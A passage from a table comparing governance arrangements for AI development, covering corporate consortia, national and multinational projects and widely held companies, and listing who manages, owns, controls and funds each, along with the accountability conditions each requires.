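| Corporate consortium | The members, as their contract provides | The joint company or its members | The members, together or separately | The members, as their contract provides | Competition authorities must be able to see the agreements, and members must be able to leave and compete. |
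| National project | The government | The government, perhaps with a contractor | The government | The treasury, with fees for contractors | Legislators and courts must be able to examine secret work, and independent experts must be able to test the system. |
| Multinational project | Appointed managers, overseen by member states | The joint project | The member states, by treaty | The member states, by an agreed formula | No single member may be able to override the others, and each government must answer to its own parliament. |
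| Widely held company | The company's board, within the host government's rules | The company | The company, with a possible veto by the host government | Shareholders, and governments through taxes | Founders and a few fund managers must not hold most of the votes, and the host government must be able to stop a dangerous model. |
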